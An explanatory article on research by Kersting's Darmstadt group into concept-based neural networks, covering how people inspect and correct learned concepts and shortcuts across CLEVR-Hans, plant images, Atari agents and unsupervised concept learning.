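# Kristian Kersting's group on how people can inspect and correct the concepts neural networks learn

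## Concepts, explanations and human correction in neural networks

A neural network that classifies images learns from labeled examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights, and a person can tell little from these weights about why the network assigned one label rather than another. One branch of explainable AI builds networks whose intermediate results are concepts. A concept is a property or category that a person can name, such as "gray" or "cube", and that the model represents separately from the others. A person can see which concepts the model found in an image and correct the model when it finds the wrong ones or uses them badly.

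Kristian Kersting's machine learning group at the Technical University of Darmstadt has worked on this kind of correction since 2019. Wolfgang Stammer is a leading author on many of the papers. He wrote his doctoral thesis there under Kersting and is now at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. *Welcome, Wolfgang Stammer!* (2025), a notice from the Neuroexplicit Models research training group, which he joined, describes his focus as models whose internal representations users can understand and interact with.

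### Shortcuts, and what a heat map leaves out

A network can achieve high accuracy while relying on the wrong concept, which is the problem the group set out to fix. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrated this with Color-MNIST, a toy dataset of colored handwritten digits. Each digit has its own color in the training images, but the test images break that pairing. A simple image network mostly learned to tell the colors apart, so it scored 100 percent on the training set and 23 percent on the test set, where random guessing would score about 10 percent.

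Color is a confounder in this dataset: a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. The rule "this color, therefore a nine" is a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that relies on a confounder and fails when the confounder is absent. (In causal inference "confounder" means something else, a common cause of two variables. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Darmstadt group, recommends keeping the word for that sense, but the papers on correcting concepts mostly use it for the misleading feature.)

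Networks learn shortcuts because ordinary training scores only the labels, not how the network arrives at them. If the confounder is easier to learn than the intended feature, or less noisy, the network tends to rely on it. The survey also notes that whether a feature is misleading depends on the task. Photographs of waterbirds usually have water in them, which is misleading if the model should classify birds by their bodies but not if it should classify them by habitat. The images alone don't show which task is intended, and this is a large part of the reason to ask a person.

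But the person first has to find out what the network is using. A common tool is a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Stammer and colleagues computed one for a zero that the network had classified as a nine. The zero had the same color as the nines in the training set. The map correctly highlighted the digit, but shape and color occupy the same pixels, so it could not show which of them mattered. It would not explain the mistake to anyone who didn't already know about the colors in the training set.

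### Correcting explanations

Heat maps had been adequate for the group's earlier work. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) proposed explanatory interactive learning (XIL), in which a person corrects the model's explanations as well as its answers. In each round, the system selects an example, predicts its label and displays an explanation of the prediction. If the label is wrong, the person supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, which ordinary interactive training would count as a success, the person marks the parts of the input that should not have influenced the prediction.

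The system then has to turn the marks into something it can learn from. Teso and Kersting's method makes copies of the example, keeps the label, and fills the marked part with random values so that part no longer predicts the label. They tested it on 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small gray patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the label in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, the network got 48 percent of the test images right. One altered copy per training image raised that to 82 percent, and three copies raised it to 85. The marks came from a simulated user rather than a person. The experiment generated this feedback from known correct answers and assumed it was complete and free of mistakes.

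The next year, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test with real data and a biologist in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They photographed small discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some from plants infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel, and a hyperspectral camera recorded them in many narrow bands of wavelength, including some beyond visible light. The dataset had 2,410 samples, 504 healthy and 1,906 infected, and the network separated the two classes with 99 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class). This score looked suspiciously good because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

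Heat maps showed why. For healthy samples the network used the leaf. For infected samples it used the agar, even where the spots were plain to see, and measurements confirmed that the gel under infected leaves reflected light differently. A plant physiologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned her judgment into a mask for every image and retrained the network with an extra penalty, which in simplified form is

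penalty = λ · Σ (A · gradient)²

The sum runs over positions in the image. A is 1 on the background and 0 on the leaf, the gradient measures how strongly the prediction depends on each position, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to getting the labels right. Training now penalized the network for relying on the agar but not for relying on the leaf.

After retraining, the heat maps highlighted the leaf tissue, often the disease spots themselves, and accuracy fell from 99 to 95 percent. That drop is little evidence that the network got worse, because the test images still contained the agar, so the old shortcut still worked on them. Schramowski and colleagues therefore also tested both networks on images whose background they had replaced with a uniform filling. When the filling was the average value of the background, the original network scored 81 percent and the corrected one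 87. When it was the average of the whole image, they scored 50 (chance level for two classes) and 82. The size of the improvement thus depended heavily on the filling, and no properly unconfounded set of photographs existed. I would still put more weight on these scores than on the improved heat maps, because the researchers chose λ by inspecting the heat maps.

The same repair did not fully work on ordinary color versions of the photographs. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000 and never got the network to ignore the background entirely. They also say the whole approach works only if the explanation reflects what the network really uses and the person's feedback is right.

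A mask can separate leaf from agar because the two occupy different pixels, but in Color-MNIST masking out the color would also mask out the digit. Recolored copies of the digits would work, but making them amounts to removing the confounder from the dataset by hand. Stammer and colleagues cite an earlier penalty method that reached only 31 percent on a version of the test with inverted colors. In 2021 they instead gave the model an intermediate layer of named concepts, so that a person could object to "color" itself.

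### Concept bottleneck models

The usual name for a model with such a layer comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The model has two parts. The concept module, g, turns an image x into a list of concept values, and the predictor, f, turns that list into the answer:

answer = f(g(x))

The predictor receives only the concepts, not the image, hence the name "bottleneck". Some of the Darmstadt papers call g the bottleneck network or concept embedding module, and f the reasoning module. Training requires images labeled with both the correct answer and the correct concept values. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black, and 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs.

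The bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate on the birds. A standard network named the wrong species in 17.5 percent of test photographs, compared with 24 percent for a bottleneck model whose two parts were trained separately and about 20 percent when they were trained together. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did as well as the standard network or slightly better. On the birds, only about 3 percent of the predicted concept values were wrong.

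However, named concepts do not keep confounders out. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 63 percent of the test images wrong, and the bottleneck models still got 48 to 50 percent wrong. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to several species sharing each concept, so that a concept appears against many backgrounds. None of the 112 attributes describes the background, so the background could cause errors only through g.

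Interest in these models has still grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Kersting and Stammer co-wrote, covers two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. One advantage it lists is that a person can tell whether an error comes from poor detection of concepts or from faulty reasoning over correct ones.

### Two errors and two kinds of repair

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model has to tell crows from gulls using two concepts, "black wings" and "water in the background", each with the value 1 for yes or 0 for no. The predictor computes a score:

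score = 1 − 2 · (black wings) + w · (water)

A positive score means gull and a negative one means crow. The weight w is how much the water counts, and it should be 0 for this task. The model now receives a photograph of a crow on a beach.

In the first case w is 0, as it should be, but glare on the feathers makes the concept module wrongly output 0 for "black wings". The score is 1 and the answer is "gull". A person who looks at the concept values can spot the error and change "black wings" to 1. The score then becomes −1 and the answer changes to "crow".

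In the second case the concept module correctly detects black wings and water. But in training the gulls were mostly by the sea and the crows were not, and the predictor learned w = 3. The score is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, so the answer is again "gull". The person finds no false value to correct. Entering that there is no water would produce the right answer, but it would be untrue. It would also leave w unchanged, and w needs to change because otherwise the next crow on a beach would be classified as a gull again.

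An intervention overwrites a predicted concept value for one input without changing the model's weights, so it suits the first case. Koh and colleagues tested it with another simulated user, replacing predicted values with recorded correct ones. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, accuracy did not rise much until several groups of concepts were corrected. In one x-ray model, whose training put little weight on getting the concepts right, entering the true values made the predictions slightly worse. The numbers in that model's bottleneck no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so the predictor had not learned to work with true values.

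A revision is a lasting change to the concepts a model holds or to how it uses them. Setting w to 0 revises how the model uses a concept, and it repairs the predictor for every later photograph. In a real network, a person is unlikely to edit a weight by hand. Stammer and colleagues instead retrain the model on feedback about which concepts should not count. Revisions can also change the concept module. In later work from the group, a model keeps each learned concept in its own "prototype slot", where a person can inspect and change it.

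Interventions are an inefficient way to correct a recurring fault. If glare spoils a thousand photographs, somebody has to correct the concept "black wings" a thousand times. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues objected in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2024) that models normally use an intervention once and then discard it. They proposed a memory that reapplies it to similar images.

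Steinmann and colleagues also describe models whose list of concepts is too short for the task. Such a model can answer wrongly even if every concept value is correct and the predictor relies on nothing irrelevant. If the model had to tell crows from ravens, "black wings" and "water in the background" would not help, whatever their values or weights. Somebody would have to add a concept, perhaps the shape of the tail.

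## Correcting the concepts a network uses to decide

The crow-and-gull model had correct concept values but gave the wrong answer because it put too much weight on water. Stammer and colleagues addressed this kind of fault in *Right for the Right Concept*. Their model shows a person which concepts its predictor used, and further training penalizes the predictor for using the ones the person rejects.

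### From an image to a table of concepts

The model works on computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its concept module uses Slot Attention, an existing method for splitting a scene into objects. An image encoder first turns the picture into a grid of features. Ten slots, each a part of the internal representation reserved for one object, then compete for the grid's cells, because each cell divides its attention among the slots. After three rounds, each slot should cover one object, and the module predicts that object's shape, size, color, material and position.

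The result is a table with a row for each object and a column for each attribute value. For shape, size and color, the module sets the most likely value to 1 and the others to 0. Here is a shortened, invented example with a large gray cube and a large red cylinder:

| Object | Cube | Cylinder | Large | Gray | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor is a Set Transformer, a network that takes an unordered set as input. This suits the table because the order of its rows is arbitrary, and the class of a scene does not depend on which slot represents which object.

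The table alone does not tell a person which entries mattered for the answer. For that, Stammer and colleagues use a method called Integrated Gradients, which gives each entry j an importance score:

importance of j = (z_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + α(z − b))/∂z_j dα

Here z is the table, b is a baseline table of zeros, and g is the predictor's score for a class. Stammer and colleagues call the concept module h, although it was g in the formula for concept bottleneck models. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the real table. The integral averages how strongly the score depends on entry j along the way, and the factor in front is how much that entry changed in total.

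For the crow-and-gull model the calculation is easy. Its score for "gull" was 1 − 2 · (black wings) + 3 · (water), and both concepts had the value 1. Black wings therefore gets an importance of −2 and water gets 3. Stammer and colleagues keep only the positive scores, which would leave water as the explanation for the wrong answer. (Their printed formula has "min" where it needs "max". As printed, it would keep only the negative scores, but the accompanying text asks for the positive ones.)

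The model also highlights every object with at least one sufficiently important entry. For the scene above, a person might see the cube highlighted and, next to it, "gray" listed as one of the reasons.

### Turning objections into a penalty

The person's feedback enters training through an explanation loss:

explanation loss = λ · Σ r(A_v, e_h) + (1 − λ) · Σ r(A_s, e_g)

Both sums run over the training images, and the symbols have these meanings:

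- e_h is the visual explanation, meaning the image regions that the model highlights.
- A_v is the person's mask for the image, which marks regions as relevant or irrelevant.
- e_g is the table of importance scores for the concepts.
- A_s is the person's feedback on that table, with a 1 or a 0 for each entry.
- r is a function that measures how far the explanation conflicts with the feedback.
- λ sets how much the visual feedback counts relative to the feedback on concepts.

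Training adds this loss to the usual penalty for wrong labels. In the experiments, Stammer and colleagues used only the loss's visual half for an ordinary network with heat maps, and only its concept half for the concept model.

They also used two versions of r. Positive feedback marks the entries that the predictor should use, and r is then the squared difference between the marks and the importance scores:

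r = Σ (A_s − e_g)²

This pushes the importance of the marked entries toward 1 and that of all other entries toward 0. Negative feedback marks entries that the predictor should not use. The penalty is then the one that discouraged the sugar beet network from using the agar, with table entries in place of image positions:

r = Σ (A_s · gradient)²

For the rule "never use gray", A_s is 1 in the gray column and 0 everywhere else, so the predictor can still use any other concept. A person needs to know only one mistake to give negative feedback like this, whereas positive feedback requires knowing the whole correct rule.

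Feedback on concepts can also cover many images at once. "Never use gray" can apply to one image, every image of a class or the entire dataset. A mask drawn on one photograph is of little use for the next, because the objects are in different places.

### The CLEVR-Hans test

To test the method, Stammer and colleagues needed images in which the confounder and the relevant feature occupy the same pixels, as in Color-MNIST, but with more complicated rules. They created CLEVR-Hans with the software behind CLEVR, an existing collection of artificial scenes. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

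| Class | Rule | Confounder in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always gray |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, these pairings no longer hold, because the large cube has a random color and the small sphere can be rubber or metal. Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. The validation images contain the same confounders as the training images, so a model that scores much better on the validation images than on the test images has probably learned a shortcut.

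CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them confounded. It includes the three classes above and adds rules about position and number. One class, for example, has a small cyan object in front of two red ones, and another has three spheres in the left half of the image.

Stammer and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points. The table shows the average balanced accuracy in percent.

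| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 validation | CLEVR-Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary network, corrected heat maps | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Concept model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Concept model, corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

Correcting the heat maps barely helped on CLEVR-Hans3. A simulated user supplied the exact outlines of the relevant objects, and afterwards the heat maps did highlight those objects. But in Stammer and colleagues' breakdown by class, apparently from a single run, the network recognized only 12 percent of the class 1 test images both before and after the correction. It assigned most of the rest to class 2. The metal sphere had almost no effect on accuracy, so the gray cube caused nearly all of the drop.

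Heat maps did better on CLEVR-Hans7, where correcting them raised test accuracy by almost five points. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 43 to 73 percent. Large gray cubes appear on their own in more images of other classes in this dataset, which makes gray a less reliable sign of class 1. The masks may also have helped by directing the network to the cylinder, although they could not mark the cube's color as irrelevant. Feedback on image regions is therefore not necessarily useless against this kind of confounder.

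The concept model was better even before correction, but it still learned the shortcuts and scored 17 points lower on test than on validation on CLEVR-Hans3. Correction closed about half of that gap. Much of the remaining error seems to have come from the concept module. When Stammer and colleagues gave the predictor the true table for every scene instead of the predicted one, the corrected model was almost perfect on the test images.

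Stammer and colleagues also measured how far the importance scores were from the true rules. Correction reduced this error by 73 percent on CLEVR-Hans3 and by 54 percent on CLEVR-Hans7. Some improvement was expected because the training penalized this difference. But the error fell by only 29 percent for the two classes that require counting, compared with 62 to 73 percent for the other classes. The researchers suspect that the Set Transformer counts badly. If so, the feedback identified the right concepts, but the predictor could not combine them well. Accuracy on the counting classes still rose, from 78 to 92 percent for the class with two red objects and from 90 to 94 percent for the class with three spheres.

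### One rule for every image

The corrected models in the table received the complete class rules as positive feedback. In a separate experiment, Stammer and colleagues gave the concept model only the rule "never use gray" for all images of CLEVR-Hans3. This is closer to what a person might do after noticing "gray" in a few explanations.

Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0 to 83.6 percent, so the rule repaired most of the fault it was aimed at. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 percent. Stammer and colleagues describe this as a minor advantage, but the two results together imply a loss elsewhere. Balanced accuracy is the average over the three classes, so multiplying it by three, subtracting class 1 and dividing by two gives the average for classes 2 and 3:

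before: (3 × 81.71 − 52.98) / 2 ≈ 96.1

after: (3 × 83.26 − 83.59) / 2 ≈ 83.1

The other two classes thus fell by about 13 points on average. Results varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points for overall accuracy after correction and more than 8 for class 1. The overall gain of 1.5 points is well within that spread, and the exact size of the loss is also uncertain.

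The cause of the loss is unclear, since none of the three class rules involves gray and the predictor therefore did not need the concept. With gray discouraged, the predictor may have relied more on another shortcut that the rule against gray did not cover, such as the metal sphere in class 2. Or the penalty may have made training less stable. Separate results for classes 2 and 3 would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives figures only for class 1 and for all classes together. Someone who checked only the class they had set out to repair would have missed the loss.

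### How much the correction itself contributed

The best result, 91.3 percent, depended on a simulated user who knew everything about the task and whose feedback contained the correct class rule for every training image. A person who knew these rules could write them as a short program that reads the table of objects, without training a predictor. The experiment shows that the explanation loss can transfer complete and correct knowledge to a network. It is much weaker evidence about people who have only a partial idea of what is wrong, and for them the mixed result of "never use gray" is probably a better guide.

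The comparison with the ordinary network is also uneven. Stammer and colleagues had already trained the concept module on the original CLEVR scenes, with labels for every object's attributes, so it could tell "gray" from "cube" before it received a scene in which all large cubes were gray. The ordinary network had only the class labels. Some of the difference between 70.3 and 81.7 percent may come from the extra labels rather than from using concepts.

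The step from 81.7 to 91.3 percent is a fairer measure of the correction, because both models had the same architecture and pretrained concept module. Apart from the feedback, their training settings differed only in the initial learning rate, which controls the size of the weight changes and was ten times higher for the corrected model. The explanation loss also needed a weight of 1,000 on CLEVR-Hans3 but only 10 on CLEVR-Hans7. A user with a new dataset would have to find a suitable value, and ordinary validation images would be a poor guide if they also contained the confounder.

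Other researchers have continued to use CLEVR-Hans. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) again found that the uncorrected concept model did worse on the test images than on the validation images. A person does not always have to correct the predictor after training. NEUMANN, a rule-based system described in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming* (2025), avoids the confounders with a pretrained Slot Attention module and carefully designed background knowledge, which people supply before training.

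*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a more recent method from Kersting, Stammer and researchers in Berlin, needs no feedback about particular shortcuts. It trains the predictor together with two modules that each select a few concepts from an image. One selects concepts that support the right answer, and the other selects concepts to mislead the predictor, which has to learn to answer correctly or abstain. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues report that the method reduces the effect of shortcuts, although they did not design it for that purpose.

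### Removing a concept from a game-playing agent

The group has also corrected concepts in systems that choose actions. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to agents that play Atari video games and learn through reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error.

An object extractor first lists the objects on the screen with their positions and colors. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. The right action often depends on these relations. For example, whether a paddle should move up or down depends on its distance from the ball, not on its own height. A small neural network learns to choose actions from the relations. Finally, an algorithm converts this network into a decision tree, which a person can read as a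 sequence of yes-or-no tests on concepts.

One of the games was Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent beat the computer-controlled opponent by an average of 17.2 points, compared with 14.6 for a human player. But the decision tree showed that the agent largely ignored the ball. In one example from the poster by Delfosse and colleagues, it moved up because of its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle.

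This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball. Delfosse and colleagues sampled positions from 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between their heights. The ball also flickers, which may have made the paddle the more reliable signal. Ordinary deep networks had learned a similar shortcut, but their heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player.

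To check this, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. Both the ordinary agents and the concept agents dropped to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the concept agent. The new agent could play with the opponent hidden, and the correction did not hurt its play in the normal game, which it won by 17.5 points on average.

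Removing a concept is a stricter correction than the explanation loss. The loss discourages the predictor from using gray, whereas an agent without the opponent in its table cannot use the opponent's position at all. Removal also prevents legitimate uses of the concept. A person playing Pong might watch the opponent to aim the ball away from it. The corrected agent could not do this and won with steep shots that are hard to return. Deleting a concept would not be an option in a game where it is sometimes essential and sometimes misleading.

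The researchers, who understood both the game and the agent, made the correction themselves. They also had nearly perfect concept values, because the object extractor read positions from the game's memory instead of recognizing objects in the picture. To simulate a less reliable extractor, they hid 5 percent of the objects and shifted the positions by a few pixels. Versions of the agent that kept the neural network instead of the decision tree still learned about as well in eight of the nine games.

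Concepts alone did not make the agents robust to changes in a game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the game easier or left it equally hard for people. In one version of Pong, for example, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Every kind of agent did worse on the altered games overall. The concept agents had the smallest drop, about 20 percent, but 128 people who played 15 of the games adapted far better than the agents.

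## Inspecting and revising concepts that a network learned itself

The concept module of the CLEVR-Hans model depended on labels for every object's attributes. Such labels take a lot of work to produce, and someone has to decide in advance which concepts the task needs. The Darmstadt group therefore also built networks that learn concepts with little or no labeling. These concepts may not match the ones a person would use, so a person first has to find out what the network has learned, and may then have to separate, merge or delete some of its concepts.

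### Learning from pairs of images

In *Interactive Disentanglement* (2021), Stammer, Memmel and colleagues proposed the Interactive Concept Swapping Network, which learns from pairs of images that share at least one property. For each pair, the network receives the kind of property the images share, such as color, but not its value, such as blue.

The network compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. An encoder first turns the image into 512 numbers that mix all its properties. For each category (color, shape and size), a small network extracts the relevant information and compares it with a set of prototype slots, each reserved for one concept. The slots start out as random vectors. The comparison gives every slot a similarity score, and the scores within a category add up to 1.

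A second calculation then sharpens the scores:

value of slot k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ exp(s_i / τ)

Here s_k is the score of slot k, the sum runs over all slots in the category, and τ is a number called the temperature. Suppose an object's scores for three color slots are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The values then depend on τ as follows:

| τ | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
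| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At τ = 1, the exact mixture of values could encode the object's particular shade. At τ = 0.01, the code contains only the choice of slot, so different shades of blue can share a slot and the reconstruction shows one typical blue. Stammer and colleagues lowered τ in steps from 2 to 0.00001 during training. They found that using a small τ too early could lead to a poor assignment of concepts to slots.

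The falling temperature forces the network to choose a slot, and the swap makes that slot stand for a color. For example, the network might see a large blue circle and a small blue triangle, which share only their color. It swaps their color codes before reconstruction, so it has to reconstruct each image with the other's color code. Training penalizes pixel-by-pixel differences between each image and its reconstruction. If the color code also contained the shape, the swap would bring the wrong shape into both reconstructions. The penalty is therefore lowest when the color code contains only what the two images have in common.

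### Repairing a shared slot

The researchers tested the network on computer-generated images, each with one flat shape in the center. The shape was a circle, triangle, square or pentagon, either large or small, in one of four colors with varying shades. To measure how much information the codes contained, they trained a probe, a simple separate classifier, to identify the combination of shape, size and color from the code alone.

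With a decision tree as the probe, accuracy was 99.92 percent before any correction. The best of the other models, which had learned from the same pairs but averaged their shared codes, reached 97.28 percent. When the researchers replaced swapping with averaging in their own network, accuracy fell to 68.84 percent. The standard deviation over five runs was 39 points, so averaging seems to have worked in some runs and failed badly in others. But swapping lowered accuracy from 75 to 61 percent in another model with discrete codes but no prototype slots.

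A person can inspect the concepts in two ways. The network can display groups of images that use the same slot, or it can generate a typical image for a slot. In two of the five runs, the researchers found that pentagons and circles shared a slot. They had provided six slots per category, more than the four shapes needed, so they could assign the pentagons to an empty one. They retrained the network with an extra penalty:

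penalty = average of (value of the new slot − 1)² over all pentagon images

In all five runs, the researchers also penalized the use of slots that a concept activated only rarely. They found the faults by looking at the codes of 32 example images, one for each combination, but used the dataset's true labels to pick out the pentagons for retraining.

After these corrections, the probe scored 100 percent. This is little evidence that correction helps, because the first score was only 0.08 points lower. The first score is also surprising, since pentagons and circles shared a slot in two runs. The probe must still have distinguished them, presumably from small differences elsewhere in the code. A high probe score therefore shows that the information is present somewhere in the code, but not that each concept has its own slot, which a person needs in order to inspect and correct the concept. Better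 evidence that correction worked is that images with the same concept had almost identical codes afterward.

Stammer and colleagues also added concepts. To teach the network half-circles, they assigned the new shape to an unused slot and penalized changes to the codes of familiar images, so that the network would not forget the old shapes. Adding a new category took more preparation. In one experiment, about half of the objects had a white spot, which was treated as unimportant during the first round of training. An additional part of the network stored whatever the color, shape and size codes left out. Later, the researchers replaced this part with a new set of prototype slots and trained only the new components, using pairs that shared the presence or absence of a spot. In both experiments the probe could then identify the new concept, but adding spots would have been harder if the network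 had not included the additional part from the start.

All of this work used images with one object and a few clearly distinct properties. The researchers note that reconstruction may not be enough to learn finer concepts and that more complex images would first need a method for separating the objects.

### A table of concepts without labels

*Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst and colleagues, 2024) dropped the pairs as well, and learns from unlabeled images in two stages. The first stage uses SysBinder, an existing network that assigns each object a slot and divides the slot into blocks. SysBinder learns by reconstructing images, and its blocks tend to specialize. For example, one may mostly contain shape and another color. At this stage the blocks still contain continuous numbers, 2,048 in total for each object.

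In the second stage, the HDBSCAN algorithm looks for clusters of similar encodings within each block and determines the number of clusters itself. The method stores a few representative encodings from each cluster in a table, along with the cluster's number. For a new object, it finds the most similar stored encoding for each block and looks up its cluster number. The object's description is a list of at most 16 concepts with names such as "H5", meaning cluster 5 in block H.

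A person can't tell from the label "H5" what the concept stands for. To find out, they can ask for example images of H5 or compare them with examples of H1. The model can replace H5 with H1 in an object's encoding and generate the resulting image. If the object changes from a cube to a sphere, block H probably encodes shape. A person can also look up which concepts have similar encodings.

Corrections to the table do not require retraining the network that produced the encodings:

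- If two clusters both contain purple objects, a person can merge them by giving them the same number.
- If a cluster or a single stored example makes no sense, a person can delete it.
- If a concept is missing, a person can add encodings of objects that have it.

The table cannot repair a first stage that mixed shape and color in the same block. That would require further training of SysBinder itself.

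Reducing 2,048 numbers to 16 cluster numbers loses little information. The researchers again trained decision trees as probes, this time to predict each object's shape, color, size and material. With 2,000 training examples on CLEVR scenes, the probes were 97.3 percent accurate on the cluster numbers and 98.9 percent on the continuous encodings. With only 20 examples, the probes were more accurate on the cluster numbers, at 88.6 percent compared with 79.1. Some of this advantage may come from the choice of probe, since a decision tree with 20 examples can easily pick a misleading feature out of 2,048. The comparison is still relevant, because a person who wants to name the concepts will also have few examples.

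### Solving Sudoku with images

A harder test was CLEVR-Sudoku, in which images of objects replace the digits of a Sudoku puzzle. For example, all images for the digit 1 might show yellow spheres. The solver receives up to ten example images per digit and uses them to train a decision tree that translates concepts into digits. An ordinary Sudoku program then completes the grid. In the main test, 51 of the 81 cells contain images, and a single wrong digit can make the puzzle unsolvable. An easy version distinguishes the digits only by shape and color, while the full version also uses size and material.

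The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three trained models. The last row is for a concept module that learned from labels.

| Concepts | Easy, 1 example | Easy, 10 examples | Full, 1 example | Full, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6.1 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 38.2 |
| Corrected by GPT-4 | 34.6 | 61.8 | 1.1 | 27.8 |
| Corrected by simulated user | 54.4 | 70.1 | 3.2 | 49.0 |
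| Learned from labels | 35.2 | 44.4 | 54.9 | 77.7 |

The concepts were useful even without correction, whereas SysBinder's own discrete codes solved none of the puzzles. On the easy version with ten examples, the unlabeled concepts beat the ones learned from labels. The researchers suggest that redundancy helps the unlabeled concepts, because several of them can represent the same color, so an error in one does less damage. On the full version with ten examples, the uncorrected concepts gave the wrong digit for only 4.5 percent of the images, but those errors were enough to spoil most of the puzzles.

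Corrections based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process both images and text, had mixed results. The researchers asked it to describe the example objects for each concept. They deleted a concept if its examples had no property in common according to these descriptions, and merged two concepts if all their examples shared one. This helped when the solver had few examples per digit. But GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently, so the researchers removed or merged some useful concepts. On the full version with ten examples, the solver completed fewer puzzles after GPT-4's corrections than without any corrections.

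The simulated user improved the results in every column. *Neural Concept Binder* calls these corrections "human", but they came from a decision tree trained to predict the objects' true properties from the concepts. The researchers deleted the concepts that this tree hardly used and merged none. Deletion probably helped because some blocks contained an object's position or other irrelevant information. With one example per digit, a solver can easily mistake such a concept for the one that distinguishes the digits. The best corrections therefore relied on labels, even though the method had learned its concepts without them. A real person would have to go through the clusters and judge their relevance by eye.

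The results also differed greatly between the three models. On the full version with ten examples, the standard deviation was 27 points before the simulated user's corrections and 37 after. Each correction started from the same three models, so this spread does not negate the average gain, but three models are a small sample. After excluding models whose first stage had visibly failed, the researchers reported 72.7 percent, close to the result for concepts learned from labels. They gave no uncorrected score for the remaining models, so readers cannot tell how much the corrections contributed to that figure.

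The researchers also tried adding a concept. They took a block that encoded position and reduced its many clusters to "left" and "right", either by merging clusters or by replacing them with encodings of a few chosen examples. Both methods worked in the one model they tested. Choosing examples is less work because a person does not have to inspect every existing cluster.

### Switching off gray

The same method offered another way to correct a shortcut. The researchers used a simplified version of CLEVR-Hans3 in which the rules concerned single objects and the color gray was the confounder. A predictor given the learned concepts scored 99.2 percent on validation images with the same confounder but 79.3 percent on test images without it.

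They first corrected the predictor with the explanation loss from the earlier CLEVR-Hans work. Then they tried setting every concept for "gray" to zero and retraining the predictor, much as the Pong researchers had removed the opponent's paddle. Both corrections raised test accuracy, but setting the concepts to zero raised it more and didn't require balancing the explanation loss against the ordinary one. The researchers tested only one model, so the difference between the two corrections may not be reliable.

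Finding every concept for gray takes some care. In one explanation of large gray cubes in *Neural Concept Binder*, four of the five important concepts involved gray, and one of those four also covered red objects. Switching that concept off would also remove some information about red. None of the three classes depends on red, but the same correction could do harm in another task.

Learning concepts from a few labels may be a good compromise. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) combined concepts learned from a small set of labels with a system that learns logical rules. With concept labels for 5 percent of the training images, about 450, the combined system reached 97.0 percent accuracy on the original CLEVR-Hans3 test without human correction. Rule-based systems with full labels scored about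 the same. With only 90 labeled images, accuracy fell to 71 percent and varied widely between runs.

### Moving to photographs

The concepts described so far came from artificial scenes. In *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), the Darmstadt group used pretrained models to find concepts in photographs. An object detector marks the objects. A method based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then describes the whole photograph and each detected object with words from a fixed vocabulary. Only the simple predictor that combines these concepts needs training.

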